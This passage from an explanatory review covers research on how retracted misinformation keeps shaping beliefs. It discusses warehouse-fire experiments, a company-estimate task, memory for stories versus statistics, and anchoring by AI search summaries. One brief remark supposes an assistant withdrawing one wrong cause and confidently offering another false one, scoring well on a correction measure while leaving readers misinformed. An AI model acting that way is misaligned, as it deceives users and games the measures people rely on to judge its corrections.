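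When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of these 61 students, across all three groups, blamed the flammable materials, although about 65% had referred to them at least once as if they had been there. A study that asked only this question would have found little sign of the mistaken belief.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, some were given another cause after learning that the closet was empty. They read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and several emptied steel drums, which suggested arson. The table gives average counts per student.

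| | Paint, never retracted | Paint, retracted | Paint, retracted, then arson | Arson only, no paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers fitting the paint theory | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Answers fitting arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct references to paint or cylinders | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The bare retraction did almost nothing. Measured against the arson-only group, it removed 0.18 of a shift of 2.22, or 8%, while the retraction with a replacement removed 77%. The 8% is rough because the arson-only group is a fair baseline only for students who also read about arson. Evidence of arson gives students a reason to stop thinking about paint, so students who had neither theory would probably have scored a little above 2.10. Even so, the gap between the bare retraction (4.14) and the retraction with a replacement (2.60) is large for groups of about twenty.

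The bottom row shows that students who had read about arson still mentioned the paint or the cylinders about as often as the other students who had read about them, without adding that neither had been there. They mostly used arson to explain the fire, but they still remembered the paint as part of the story. A replacement can also work even if it is false. An assistant that withdraws one wrong cause and confidently offers another could score well on this measure while leaving its reader just as misinformed.

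### A gap in the model or a lost correction

Researchers offer two main explanations, which can both be true. According to the model-updating account, readers build a situation model, a mental representation of an event that combines what they read with what they infer. In that model, the paint and cylinders explain the smoke, the explosions and the fumes. Removing them leaves those facts without a cause, so readers keep a complete but wrong model rather than accept a correct one with a gap. Offering arson as a replacement cause helps because it fills the gap.

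The retrieval-failure account is that the error happens later, when people answer questions. Memory holds both the original claim and its retraction. A question about explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, but recalling that the police withdrew the report takes effort and sometimes fails. Nearly all the students remembered the correction, but that doesn't refute the account, because they were asked about the correction directly and may not have thought of it while explaining an explosion. The shop across the street doesn't refute it either, since nobody had suggested that the shop's stock caused the fire. Better evidence against it is that students who got the replacement remembered the correction less often than students who got the bare retraction (75% against 95%) yet relied on the paint far less, though the gap in recall is about five students.

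Nearly all of this evidence comes from narratives, so applying the accounts to other forms of answer is extrapolation. One such case would be the resident with the odd-tasting water, if the assistant later withdrew its claim about chlorine.

| Form of answer | If the trouble is a gap in the model | If the trouble is a lost correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Small residue, because algae and old pipes are still on the list | Small at first, growing as the resident forgets which item the assistant withdrew |
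| Probability ("70% chlorine") | Small residue, because the number connected few facts and left 30% for other causes | Small at first, growing if the number is easier to remember than its withdrawal |
| Causal narrative | Large residue at once, because the rain, the dose and the taste no longer fit together | Largest after a delay, because every rainy day is a reminder of the narrative and none is a reminder of the correction |

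Both accounts predict that the narrative will be hard to correct, so comparing forms right after a correction would do little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ for the list after a month. The first account implies that the remedy is to supply another cause, and the second that it is to remind people of the correction. The predictions for the list assume that the resident kept several causes in mind. Someone who read only the top result and built an explanation around it has, in effect, a causal narrative.

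### Looking at the model directly

Support for the model-updating account had long been indirect, because researchers inferred the situation model from the same answers it was supposed to explain. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) measured the situation model separately. Their 435 participants in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 32, read a news report about a waterworks that stops drawing water from a river full of dead fish. In the third paragraph, a named man blames a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. In the sixth, another man says there is no evidence against the company.

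Each speaker was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of misleading reporting. Half the participants learned about the speaker just before each statement, and the other half only after they had read the statement and answered questions about it. Those nine questions measured the situation model and were asked after the accusation and again after the retraction. They covered topics such as the health risk and the likely legal consequences, and people could answer them without having heard of the company. After 45 minutes of other tasks, participants rated six statements that followed from the accusation, for example that the company should take responsibility.

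The model-updating account predicts that a speaker's credibility will matter only if readers know about it while they are building the model. If the problem is retrieval, credibility should matter in both groups, since everyone knew about it well before the final ratings. The results fit the first prediction better. Among participants who knew the speakers' records in advance, a credible accuser increased later reliance on the accusation (a standardised effect of 0.35) and a credible retractor reduced it by about as much (−0.32). Among those who found out afterwards, neither speaker's credibility had a detectable effect. Participants who knew nothing yet about the accuser trusted him about as much as those who knew he was a good journalist.

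Other results fit the account less well. The situation models could account for the whole effect of the accuser's credibility on the final ratings, but for only about a quarter of the effect of the retractor's credibility (−0.08 of −0.32). To explain the rest, Hey and colleagues suggest that participants separately remembered how credible the retractor was, which closely resembles retrieval. In the same group, the model measured before the retraction predicted the final ratings about as well as the one measured after it, as if people had kept and consulted both.

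The experiment randomly assigned credibility but only measured the models, so the claim that the models cause the later reliance rests partly on correlation. The questions may also have made participants think harder about the story than they otherwise would. Because every participant read the accusation, the final ratings show how reliance varied with credibility, but not how much of that reliance was a lingering effect of the accusation.

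### Where corrections do better

The continued influence effect is unreliable when people form impressions of other people. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were neutral, for example that he sings in the car. In the first experiment, with 301 participants, one group read that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife and later read a retraction. A second group read about the affair but saw no retraction, and a third read a harmless statement instead. The list also included a statement that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist, to make the affair part of a coherent picture.

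Participants rated John's likeability only once, at the end. An earlier series by some of the same researchers had found no continued influence, but its participants had revised their ratings after every statement, which may have drawn their attention to the latest one. The three new experiments each used a different misdeed and supporting detail. The retracted claim still affected impressions in one experiment, and participants fully discounted it in the other two.

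A likely reason is that the supporting detail fit the affair but didn't need it as an explanation. Couples see marriage therapists for many reasons, whereas an explosion in an empty closet calls for an explanation. If so, a claim resists retraction when other facts depend on it as their cause, and merely fitting with them is not enough. Lists of loosely related facts would then be easier to correct. The experiment by Musolff and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because its stories explained no event and still had a larger remaining effect after correction than bare recommendations did.

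*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. Averaged over many kinds of material, the remaining effect looks small, with a correlation of −0.05, which is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant.

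Estimates for science topics are higher. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) separated two quantities that Chan and Albarracín had pooled, and found that corrections lowered false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, while 0.39 remained. Together these give an original shift of 0.87, so corrections would have removed a little over half of it. But the two averages come largely from different experiments, and Simmons warns against citing either because the underlying studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracín also found signs that both averages are too high. Small effects seemed to be missing from the published results for both, as if researchers rarely publish corrections that fail or cases where little of the false belief persisted.

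An average over such varied material is a poor guide to any single form of answer, and the conditions that change the effect are more useful. Walter and Tukachinsky report that corrections work better when they are coherent, suit the audience's worldview and come from the source of the original error. They work less well when that source was credible, when people had met the claim repeatedly and when time passed before the correction. Delay made no difference in the warehouse experiment, but it lasted only six pages, which took minutes to read. The findings about the source imply that it helps when an assistant corrects its own mistake, but that users who trusted it in the first place will be harder to correct.

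### What survives a month

Most of these experiments measure belief within an hour of the correction. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) followed it for longer in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*. Participants rated how true they thought a set of unfamiliar headlines was, some of them false, in a layout like a social media feed. They then saw one of three corrections for each false headline: the headline repeated with a label marking it as false, the true version alone, or the false headline followed by the true one. They rated the headlines again immediately, and once more after a week in one experiment and a month in the other.

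In a pilot experiment that tested people only immediately, belief in the false headlines fell further after the two corrections that repeated the falsehood, whether or not the true version followed. Wahlheim and colleagues made no prediction about how long such gains would last. The third format also puts more on the screen and keeps people looking for longer, and the design does not control for this advantage. The same group had earlier found that showing both versions, each labelled, improved memory and the accuracy of beliefs more than showing the true version alone.

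There is little evidence that repeating a falsehood in order to correct it makes people believe it more, though researchers used to worry that it would because familiar statements tend to seem truer. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read pairs of short news articles, in which the second article sometimes corrected the cause given in the first. Students read faster when the correction reminded them of the original claim, which suggests the reminder made it easier to connect the correction to the claim. Without a reminder, students who read more slowly seemed to rely less on the false cause afterwards, though this result was tentative.

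Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded from four experiments that the format of a correction plays only a limited role, and time may well matter more. In the second experiment of *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, with about 600 participants, seeing a correction accounted for 49% of the otherwise unexplained variation in reliance on misinformation when participants were tested immediately, and 7% when they were tested after a delay. The influence of the misinformation itself faded less steeply, from 43% to 15%.

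Forgetting the correction appears to be a large part of this. Wahlheim and colleagues describe a study in which people rated false statements immediately after a correction and again a month later. Belief in the statements returned towards its starting level, but never above it, to the extent that people had forgotten the correction. The retrieval account predicts this. The warehouse readers are better evidence for the gap account, because they still relied on the false claim within minutes, when they could remember the correction. According to one theory of memory that Wahlheim and colleagues draw on, a correction that restates the falsehood strengthens the memory of the false claim along with the true one. This helps as long as the reader remembers that the true claim replaced the false one. If the reader forgets that, the false claim comes to mind more easily than before.

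The reversal share therefore depends on when an experimenter measures it. Suppose the resident's belief in chlorine is 75 after the answer, 47 after the correction, and 60 a month later. Against the original 75, the correction now seems to have removed 15 of the 35 points the answer added, or 43%. But residents who never saw a correction will have forgotten some of the answer too. If their belief has fallen to 65, and that of people who never saw the answer is still 40, the correction accounts for only 5 of the 25 points that would have remained without it, or 20%. An experiment that follows beliefs for a month must also follow an uncorrected group for just as long.

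## False stories and false numbers after retraction

In the warehouse experiments, the false claim explained the smoke and the explosions, so readers had a reason to hold on to it. They could also reasonably keep some of the belief, since a police investigator can be mistaken. Musolff and colleagues designed a task in which participants had no event to explain and should have kept none of the belief after the retraction.

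### One opinion about the wrong company

Participants estimated the percentage of positive evaluations that each of four invented companies had received. Each company had evaluations from a number of analysts, such as 16, and each evaluation was either positive or negative. The computer drew the percentage at random, separately for each company, so the best estimate without other information was 50%.

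Participants then saw the opinion of one randomly chosen analyst. For two of the companies, they learned only whether the analyst thought the company was good or bad. Musolff and colleagues call this a statistic, although it contains no figure. For the other two, participants also read a story of about 90 words praising or criticizing the company. One story commended the company's leaders for their vision and discipline and said its strong culture attracted talented people. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, write the stories to be persuasive, and presented them as the analyst's own words.

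Participants knew there was an even chance that the analyst was talking about a different company. They made an estimate, learned which company the analyst had meant, and estimated again. Each participant received one relevant and one irrelevant opinion in each form. Half of the 1,500 participants read the opinions, and the other half watched a video of an animated analyst speaking them. One in ten could win $30, and a more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of winning.

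As long as an opinion may still be relevant, it is possible to calculate how much a bare recommendation should change a belief, but not how much a story, such as a paragraph about good leadership, should add to that. If every number of positive evaluations from 0 to 16 is equally likely, one positive opinion should raise the estimate from 50 to about 69, or to about 59 if there is an even chance that the opinion concerns another company. Participants' estimates moved by 16.7 and 9.3 points on average, close to the ideal 19 and 9.

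Once participants learned that the opinion was about another company, their estimate should have returned to 50. The computer drew each company's percentage independently, so an opinion about one company has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any other, whether it is one line or ninety words long. The computer also chose at random which opinions were irrelevant, so the retraction itself gave no information about the company.

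Everyone saw an opinion, but the experiment didn't need a comparison group that saw none. Musolff and colleagues counted movement in the direction of the opinion as positive, and the computer chose at random whether each opinion was favourable, so a general habit of guessing above or below 50 cancels out.

### What remained

After the retraction, estimates were still 1.27 points from 50 in the direction of the recommendation when it had been given alone, and 4.22 points when it had come with a story. The difference of 2.95 points is nearly six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

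| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with a story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift before the retraction | 9.3 | 18.1 |
| Residue | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Reversal share | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The story moved beliefs about twice as far as the bare recommendation did, and the retraction removed a somewhat smaller share of that shift. If the retraction had removed 86% of the story's shift, as it did for the bare recommendation, about 2.5 points would have remained. On that calculation, the larger initial shift accounts for about 1.2 of the extra 2.95 points that remained after the story, and the weaker reversal accounts for the other 1.7. The split is rough, because the data are compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 2.1 points remaining after the bare recommendation was retracted. At the upper end of that range, the retraction would have removed the same share of both shifts.

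The researchers then repeated the experiment with the retraction in different places, in case participants had overlooked it or stuck too closely to their first estimate.

| Version | Participants | Residue, recommendation alone | Residue, with a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text | 750 | 0.86 | 3.27 |
| Original, video | 750 | 1.68 | 5.17 |
| Retraction on the same screen as the question | 750 | 0.09 | 2.29 |
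| Participants confirm that they have read the retraction | 750 | −0.11 | 4.27 |
| No estimate before the retraction | 1,000 | 1.03 | 3.89 |
| Participants know the opinion is irrelevant before they see it | 1,000 | 0.47 | 3.52 |

The last four versions all used video. Making the retraction more prominent had no consistent effect. The story's remaining effect was smallest when the retraction appeared on the same screen as the question, but it was above 4 points again when participants had to confirm that they had read the retraction. The story also added more points in video than in text (3.5 versus 2.4), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

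The last row is the most informative because these participants knew before the video started that the analyst was discussing another company, and their estimates still moved 3.5 points towards the analyst's view. They had no earlier belief to revise, so the cause can't be the difficulty of reasoning backwards, which Gonçalves and colleagues proposed to explain their coloured-ball results. Poor memory is not the cause either. In the text version, the screen for the second estimate repeated the whole opinion, including the story. Participants may have moved further from 50 because they could see the praise as they answered. People don't usually encounter corrections this way.

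### People who said they had ignored the story

The average residue of four points is small, but it differed greatly between people. At the end of the last two versions in the table, the researchers reminded participants of the irrelevant story and asked whether they had used it. The 555 of 2,000 participants who said yes gave estimates that were on average 10.8 points from 50, compared with 1.0 point for the 1,445 who said no.

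Musolff and colleagues infer that the first group noticed the story's influence but couldn't fully correct for it, while the second was partly influenced without knowing it. The evidence for unconscious influence is weak. Among people who denied using the story, it added only 0.89 points to the effect of the bare recommendation, which is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.096). The researchers describe this as about a third of the full effect, but that compares effects per person. Weighted by their 72% share of the sample, these people contributed only about a fifth of the total effect.

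The people who admitted using the story may have been able to correct for it. Everyone had passed a comprehension question about whether to use information on another company, but some may still have preferred going by a vague impression to typing 50 again. Answering 61 instead of 50 lowered the expected bonus by only about 35 cents if that answer was the one that counted toward the bonus, and for nine in ten participants no answer counted.

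In a further experiment, 1,000 people also rated their confidence in their final estimates from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 41.6 after a false story and 37.6 after a false bare recommendation, so participants were slightly more confident in the less accurate estimates. Confidence also correlated with distance from 50, more strongly after stories (0.36) than after bare recommendations (0.20). Musolff and colleagues read this as a failure to recognise error. Another possible explanation is that some participants took the question to be about the company. Someone who answers 50 because they know nothing about a company would reasonably report low confidence, while someone who answers 65 thinks they know something. Nobody rated their confidence before the retraction, so the experiment can't show how much the retraction reduced it.

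### A tilted starting point

The researchers attribute the effect that remains after retraction to mental simulation. When people hear about a company, they picture it and recall similar companies. A glowing description mostly brings good companies to mind, which raises readers' sense of what is normal before they weigh any evidence.

A small example shows how this could work, with invented numbers. Suppose a participant remembers ten companies, five with 70% positive evaluations and five with 30%. Their average is 50. In the model that Musolff and colleagues adapt from the economist Pedro Bordalo and others, the chance that a company comes to mind is proportional to its similarity to the information just received. The story praises leadership and culture, which the good companies tend to share. Say its similarity is 0.6 to each good company and 0.4 to each bad one. Then:

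- chance of recalling a good company = (5 × 0.6) / (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.6
- average starting belief = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54

A bare recommendation has few features to match, so its similarity to every company is low and nearly equal. If its similarity is 0.13 to good companies and 0.12 to bad ones, the chance of recalling a good company is 0.52 and the average starting belief is 50.8. Suppose the analyst's recommendation adds 9 points in each case, and the participant subtracts them after the retraction.

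| | Before any information | After companies come to mind | After the recommendation | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 50 | 50.8 | 59.8 | 50.8 |
| With a story | 50 | 54 | 63 | 54 |

The participant correctly undoes the update but returns to a starting point that the story had already moved. Under the model's assumptions, the new starting point replaces the old one because people either forget the old one or never notice the change. The model also accounts for the version in which participants knew in advance that the opinion was irrelevant, since a description can bring good companies to mind even when it is irrelevant.

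The model fits the estimates made before the retraction less well. In the model, people treat only the recommendation as evidence, and the recommendation is the same with or without a story, so the story should add about as much before the retraction as after it. It added 8.8 points before and 2.9 after. Participants presumably also took the analyst's reasons as evidence at first, which was sensible while the analyst might have been talking about the right company. They then discarded those reasons after the retraction. If so, the retraction removed two-thirds of what the story had added, and a tilted starting point has to explain only the remaining third.

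In the experiment that measured confidence, the researchers also looked directly for signs of mental simulation. Participants said they could picture the company more vividly after a false story (3.7 on a seven-point scale) than after a false bare recommendation (3.0). They also recorded themselves talking about the company for at least 20 seconds, and software rated the emotional tone of their voices. The difference in tone between favourable and unfavourable opinions was about twice as large after stories as after bare recommendations, although the question had not mentioned the analyst.

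This is good evidence that the stories affected people's impressions, but weaker evidence that those impressions changed their estimates. Participants spoke after estimating, and someone who has just rated a company at 60 may speak more warmly about it than someone who has just rated it at 50. They also had to talk for 20 seconds about an invented company, with little material except the story.

### Praise, reasons and length

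Even stories with neutral descriptions left a larger residue after a retraction than no story did, which would be unexpected if stories work by calling up good or bad companies. The researchers gave 750 people stories that began with the analyst's verdict and continued with a neutral description. One described a software company that had offices in several locations and charged its clients on a recurring basis. The description was identical whether the verdict was positive or negative. After the retraction, the residue was 1.68 points with a neutral story and 0.80 without one.

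The difference of 0.87 points was not statistically significant, but Musolff and colleagues' claim that neutral stories eliminate the extra residue is stronger than their data support. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 2.41, and its upper end equals the amount the persuasive stories added in the original text version. The gap between the two kinds of story could also be due to chance. Still, the neutral stories were about as long as the persuasive ones, so length alone probably doesn't explain why the persuasive stories left a larger residue.

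The result suggests that emotional tone matters, but removing the praise also removed the reasons. The persuasive stories gave reasons to like a company, some of them causal, such as that cost discipline protects profit margins. The neutral stories gave details such as recurring charges and several offices, which don't explain why an analyst would like a company. These stories were clear and consistent, which suggests that an orderly account is not enough to keep influencing beliefs after a retraction. But their details no longer supported the verdict, and that kind of mutual support held together the beliefs of Holyoak and Simon's students. To separate tone from reasons, a study would need to compare a story that explains a company's success in flat language, such as how long supplier contracts kept its costs steady when prices rose, with one that praises a company effusively without giving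 any reason.

The word "story" also has different meanings. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, note that researchers generally define stories by chronology and causality, with characters who pursue goals over time. The analyst's paragraph has no sequence of events. Musolff and colleagues distinguish stories, which people use as data, from narratives, which organise how people interpret data. Their experiment shows that a favourable or unfavourable description has more lasting influence after retraction than a bare verdict. It is evidence only by analogy about an assistant's causal account of why tap water tastes odd, which may contain no praise or blame.

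Claims that people judge strongly immoral do not always leave lasting damage after retraction either. In the experiments by Mickelberg and colleagues on impressions of a man called John, raters had judged all three of his supposed misdeeds about equally immoral, between −3.3 and −3.6 on a scale from −4 to 4. The claim that he had kicked his dog in the head lowered his likeability the most, by 1.51 points on a seven-point scale, and was the only one to leave a reliable effect after retraction, of 0.31 points. The claim about an affair lowered it by 0.74 points and left 0.15, about a fifth of the original effect, as with the dog claim, but too small to distinguish from zero. The claim that he had cut down his neighbours' tree lowered it by 0.69 points and left no damage.

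*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports a similar pattern in attitudes. Corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative false messages equally, but only the negative messages still had a detectable effect afterwards, because they had changed attitudes more at first. Emotional content may therefore leave a larger effect after correction partly because it changes attitudes more initially, without making the belief harder to correct.

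### Answering a story with a story

Musolff and colleagues suggest that corrections may need to take the same form as the falsehoods they target. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, reports that Zimmermann recommends answering false stories with similarly emotional stories based on the facts. None of their experiments tested this.

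Ecker and colleagues had already tested whether corrections work better as stories, in three experiments with 2,279 participants. In the first, people read news reports such as one blaming arson for a wildfire. They then read a correction explaining that a rotten power pole had fallen and started the fire. Some read this as a plain statement of the investigation's findings. Others read how a fire chief inspected the scene, found the rotten pole and worked out what had happened. Both versions contained the same essential information, and people in a pilot study had found the narrative one more vivid. The other experiments corrected common myths and more controversial claims. Narrative corrections worked no better than plain ones in any of the three experiments, whether participants answered immediately or two days later.

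This is evidence against telling a story as a general remedy, but it doesn't directly test Zimmermann's advice, because the false claims in those experiments were not glowing or damning descriptions, and the narrative corrections followed an investigator at work without trying to match the emotion of the original. The advice also has a problem in the company task, where the participant actually knows nothing about the company and no true story conveys that. A harsh story about the same company might bring the average estimate back to 50, but only by offsetting one unfounded influence with another, much as a counterexplanation can do for the firefighter students.

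### Forgetting is not correction

Stories can also affect beliefs for longer than numbers do, because people remember them better. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked participants to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. Each participant judged three products. For one they saw a statistic, such as 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews being positive. For another they read about a single review, with six or seven sentences on the experience behind it, such as Justin's dinner of stale fish with a rude waiter. For the third they received no information. The 985 people in the final sample gave estimates immediately and again a day later.

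| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Movement from 50, immediately | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Movement from 50, a day later | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Participants who recalled the type and direction of the information | 27% | 61% |

In the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the effect on beliefs fell by 73% over a day for statistics and by 32% for stories. The statistics, most of which summarised many reviews, had moved beliefs slightly more at first, but after a day the stories, each describing a single review, had about twice as much influence.

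The gap between stories and statistics came from people failing to recall the information at all. Among those who correctly remembered what kind of information they had seen and which way it pointed, beliefs faded about equally in both forms. The gap also widened when people had to keep track of more products, which is consistent with a story's details making it harder to confuse with other memories. When Graeber and colleagues asked people to picture a typical review while reading a statistic, the statistic had the same immediate effect, but more of that effect remained the next day.

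Emotional tone affected memory only modestly. Participants correctly recalled 61% of stories whose details matched the verdict and 49% of neutral ones, both far above the 27% for statistics. In the company task, however, neutral stories had no reliable extra influence after the retraction. This suggests that people remember stories for their distinctive details, but that something else, perhaps the praise or the reasons, makes a story's influence survive a retraction.

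In the study by Graeber and colleagues, the information was relevant and never retracted, so participants were right to still rely on a review a day later, and forgetting it was the mistake. In the company task, the information was retracted, so any remaining influence was an error.

Forgetting can look like correction, as in the example of the chlorine belief followed for a month, and more so for some forms of answer than others. Suppose an assistant retracts both a statistic and a story, and readers ignore both retractions. At the rates above, forgetting alone would remove 73% of the statistic's effect and 32% of the story's within a day. A researcher who credited the retractions with these declines could wrongly conclude that numbers are easier to correct than stories.

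Readers would probably also quickly forget that the analyst meant another company, because that retraction is short and has no distinctive details, much like the statistics that people forgot within a day. If readers forget the retraction before the story, the story's remaining effect on their beliefs could grow over the following days, whereas a forgotten number would have little effect left to correct. Musolff and colleagues could not observe this, because their participants finished in about 13 minutes.

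## Lists of sources and AI summaries: what people see first

Musolff and colleagues proposed that a false story has a lingering effect because it shifts people's starting point. Even an arbitrary number can do this through what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a value they have just considered. Search engines and online shops now often put an AI-written summary above the sources it summarises, and several research teams have suspected that the summary anchors how people judge everything below it.

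### A number from a wheel

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for participants who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. The 55-point difference between the two irrelevant numbers shifted the median estimate by 20 points, or about 36% of the difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

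In a second demonstration, the anchor came from the order of the material. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, so those who started with the small numbers guessed lower.

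Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust and stop too soon. Later psychologists proposed that people stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is the lowest plausible value if they are adjusting upwards and the highest if they are adjusting downwards. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found the best evidence for this in cases where people supply the anchor themselves, for example by starting from 1776 to guess the year George Washington became president. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different account for anchors that come from someone else. To decide whether the answer could be 65, people look for reasons why it might be, and they still have those reasons in mind when they make their own estimate. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued that an anchor may change how large the numbers on the scale feel without changing the belief.

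The third account applies to numbers, such as an AI system's estimate of a price, but hardly to prose. The other two predict that if a summary anchors its readers, the sources they read afterwards should change their minds less than the same sources would have if read first. Showing that a summary changes people's minds is not enough to establish anchoring, because a summary, unlike the wheel, contains information.

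### Summary first or reviews first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared reading an AI summary before customer reviews with reading it after them, using products from Amazon. Their 278 American participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product they read the seller's description, then either the AI summary or four actual reviews, and then the other. After each step they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers made favourable and unfavourable versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so a camera's autofocus was fast in one and slow in the other. The summary and the reviews agreed for half of the products and contradicted each other for the rest.

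On average, the summary moved people's attitude to the product 0.64 points towards its verdict. The table shows how this shift varied with the summary's position, calculated from the researchers' regression for a participant whose initial rating was average.

| | Favourable summary | Unfavourable summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| Summary after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

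A summary had more than twice as much influence when it came first. Unfavourable summaries had much more influence than favourable ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given most people a good opinion, leaving little room to raise it.

The reviews moved attitudes by about 1.1 points on average, and in an exploratory analysis they had the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. This is hard to reconcile with anchoring, which should have made the reviews less influential when they came after the summary.

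Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the first source anchored people's judgments. They hypothesized that final judgments would agree with whichever source came first, but they measured the average movement after each source, which was larger when the summary came first. Someone whose rating falls after the summary and rises again after the reviews has moved a lot, but may still give the same final rating as they would have in the other order.

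Under Bayes' rule, the order of evidence makes no difference, so people who have read both sources should reach the same belief whichever they read first. The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of participants' final beliefs when the two sources disagreed, assuming that a disagreement can affect people only once they have read both.

| Order | First source moved attitude by | Contrary second source moved it back by | Final position, towards the reviews |
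|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, then reviews | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Reviews, then summary | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

People sided with the reviews by a similar amount in both orders. The difference of 0.2 is too small to mean much in such a rough calculation. Order had a large effect on opinions after people had seen one source, but little, if any, after they had seen two.

The second source also tests how easily people give up what the first one told them. Contrary reviews moved people back by almost twice the shift the summary had caused, but a contrary summary undid less than half of the shift from reviews. These figures aren't comparable with the reversal shares in the warehouse or company experiments, because nobody retracted anything here. A contrary review is new evidence, and strong evidence can reasonably push people past their starting point.

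The reviews may have been more influential partly because some participants trusted people more than AI. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The reviews were also more like stories. In one, a photographer's shutter jammed mid-shoot and they had to refund the client. The summary mentioned only that customers were disappointed and that the camera didn't work properly. But it was presented as covering many customers, which should have made it stronger evidence than four reviews. In Graeber and colleagues' experiments on memory, too, a single review had more influence after a day than a statistic summarising many reviews.

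Participants ranked the reviews as the most helpful source, with the summary and the seller's description about equal. For about 28% of the products, participants ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened for only about 5%. Wang and colleagues infer that people underestimate how much summaries influence them. That is plausible, but a source can be helpful without changing a rating. Someone who reads a damning summary and then four damning reviews may find the reviews more helpful because they confirm the summary, even if only the summary lowered their rating.

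### When nobody reads the second source

The participants had to look at both sources, but shoppers and people using search engines can stop after the summary. The researchers behind a field experiment on this describe it in ProMarket. Over 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026, and for a randomly chosen group it removed AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. When an Overview appeared, people clicked on ordinary results 39.8% less often, and searches that ended without any click were 34.5% more common.

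If order matters mainly to people who read only one source, a summary at the top is influential largely because people skip what comes below it. Moving a retailer's summary below the reviews would then help shoppers who read only the first thing on the page, but make little difference to those who read everything.

Google handled 92% of AI search traffic in August 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), so its choices about when and where to show a summary affect most people who see one. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries. An AI answer appeared for 51% of health queries, 56% of general knowledge queries and 5% of shopping queries. It appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions and 16% of those phrased as statements.

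### At the top or halfway down

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, varied where an AI summary appeared on a page of health search results. Their 2,004 American participants each looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. A language model had written it from the same results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

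People who saw the favourable summary rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw the unfavourable one rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The unfavourable summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by about 0.35 points. The favourable ones had no reliable effect on either.

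Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes by roughly 0.5 points and those in the middle by roughly 0.3, so about 60% of the effect on attitudes remained when the summary was halfway down. The difference was statistically significant for favourable and unfavourable summaries combined and for unfavourable ones alone, but not for favourable ones alone. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

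The summaries contained only information already in the results, and people spent about as long on the page with one as without. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of the top position to anchoring, but their design can't distinguish anchoring from attention, since people may be more likely to read what is at the top. The summary also repeated one side of the argument and left out the other, which could influence readers wherever it appeared on the page.

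Favourable summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic and on people who trusted AI more, the two groups an error would probably mislead most. At the end of the study, the researchers debriefed participants who had read something false but didn't ask about their attitudes again, so the study didn't measure how much of a false summary's influence remained.

### The same facts as links or as a synthesis

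Xu and colleagues added a summary to a list of sources. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared AI summaries with lists in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. They proposed that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources themselves, and that a ready-made summary removes that work.

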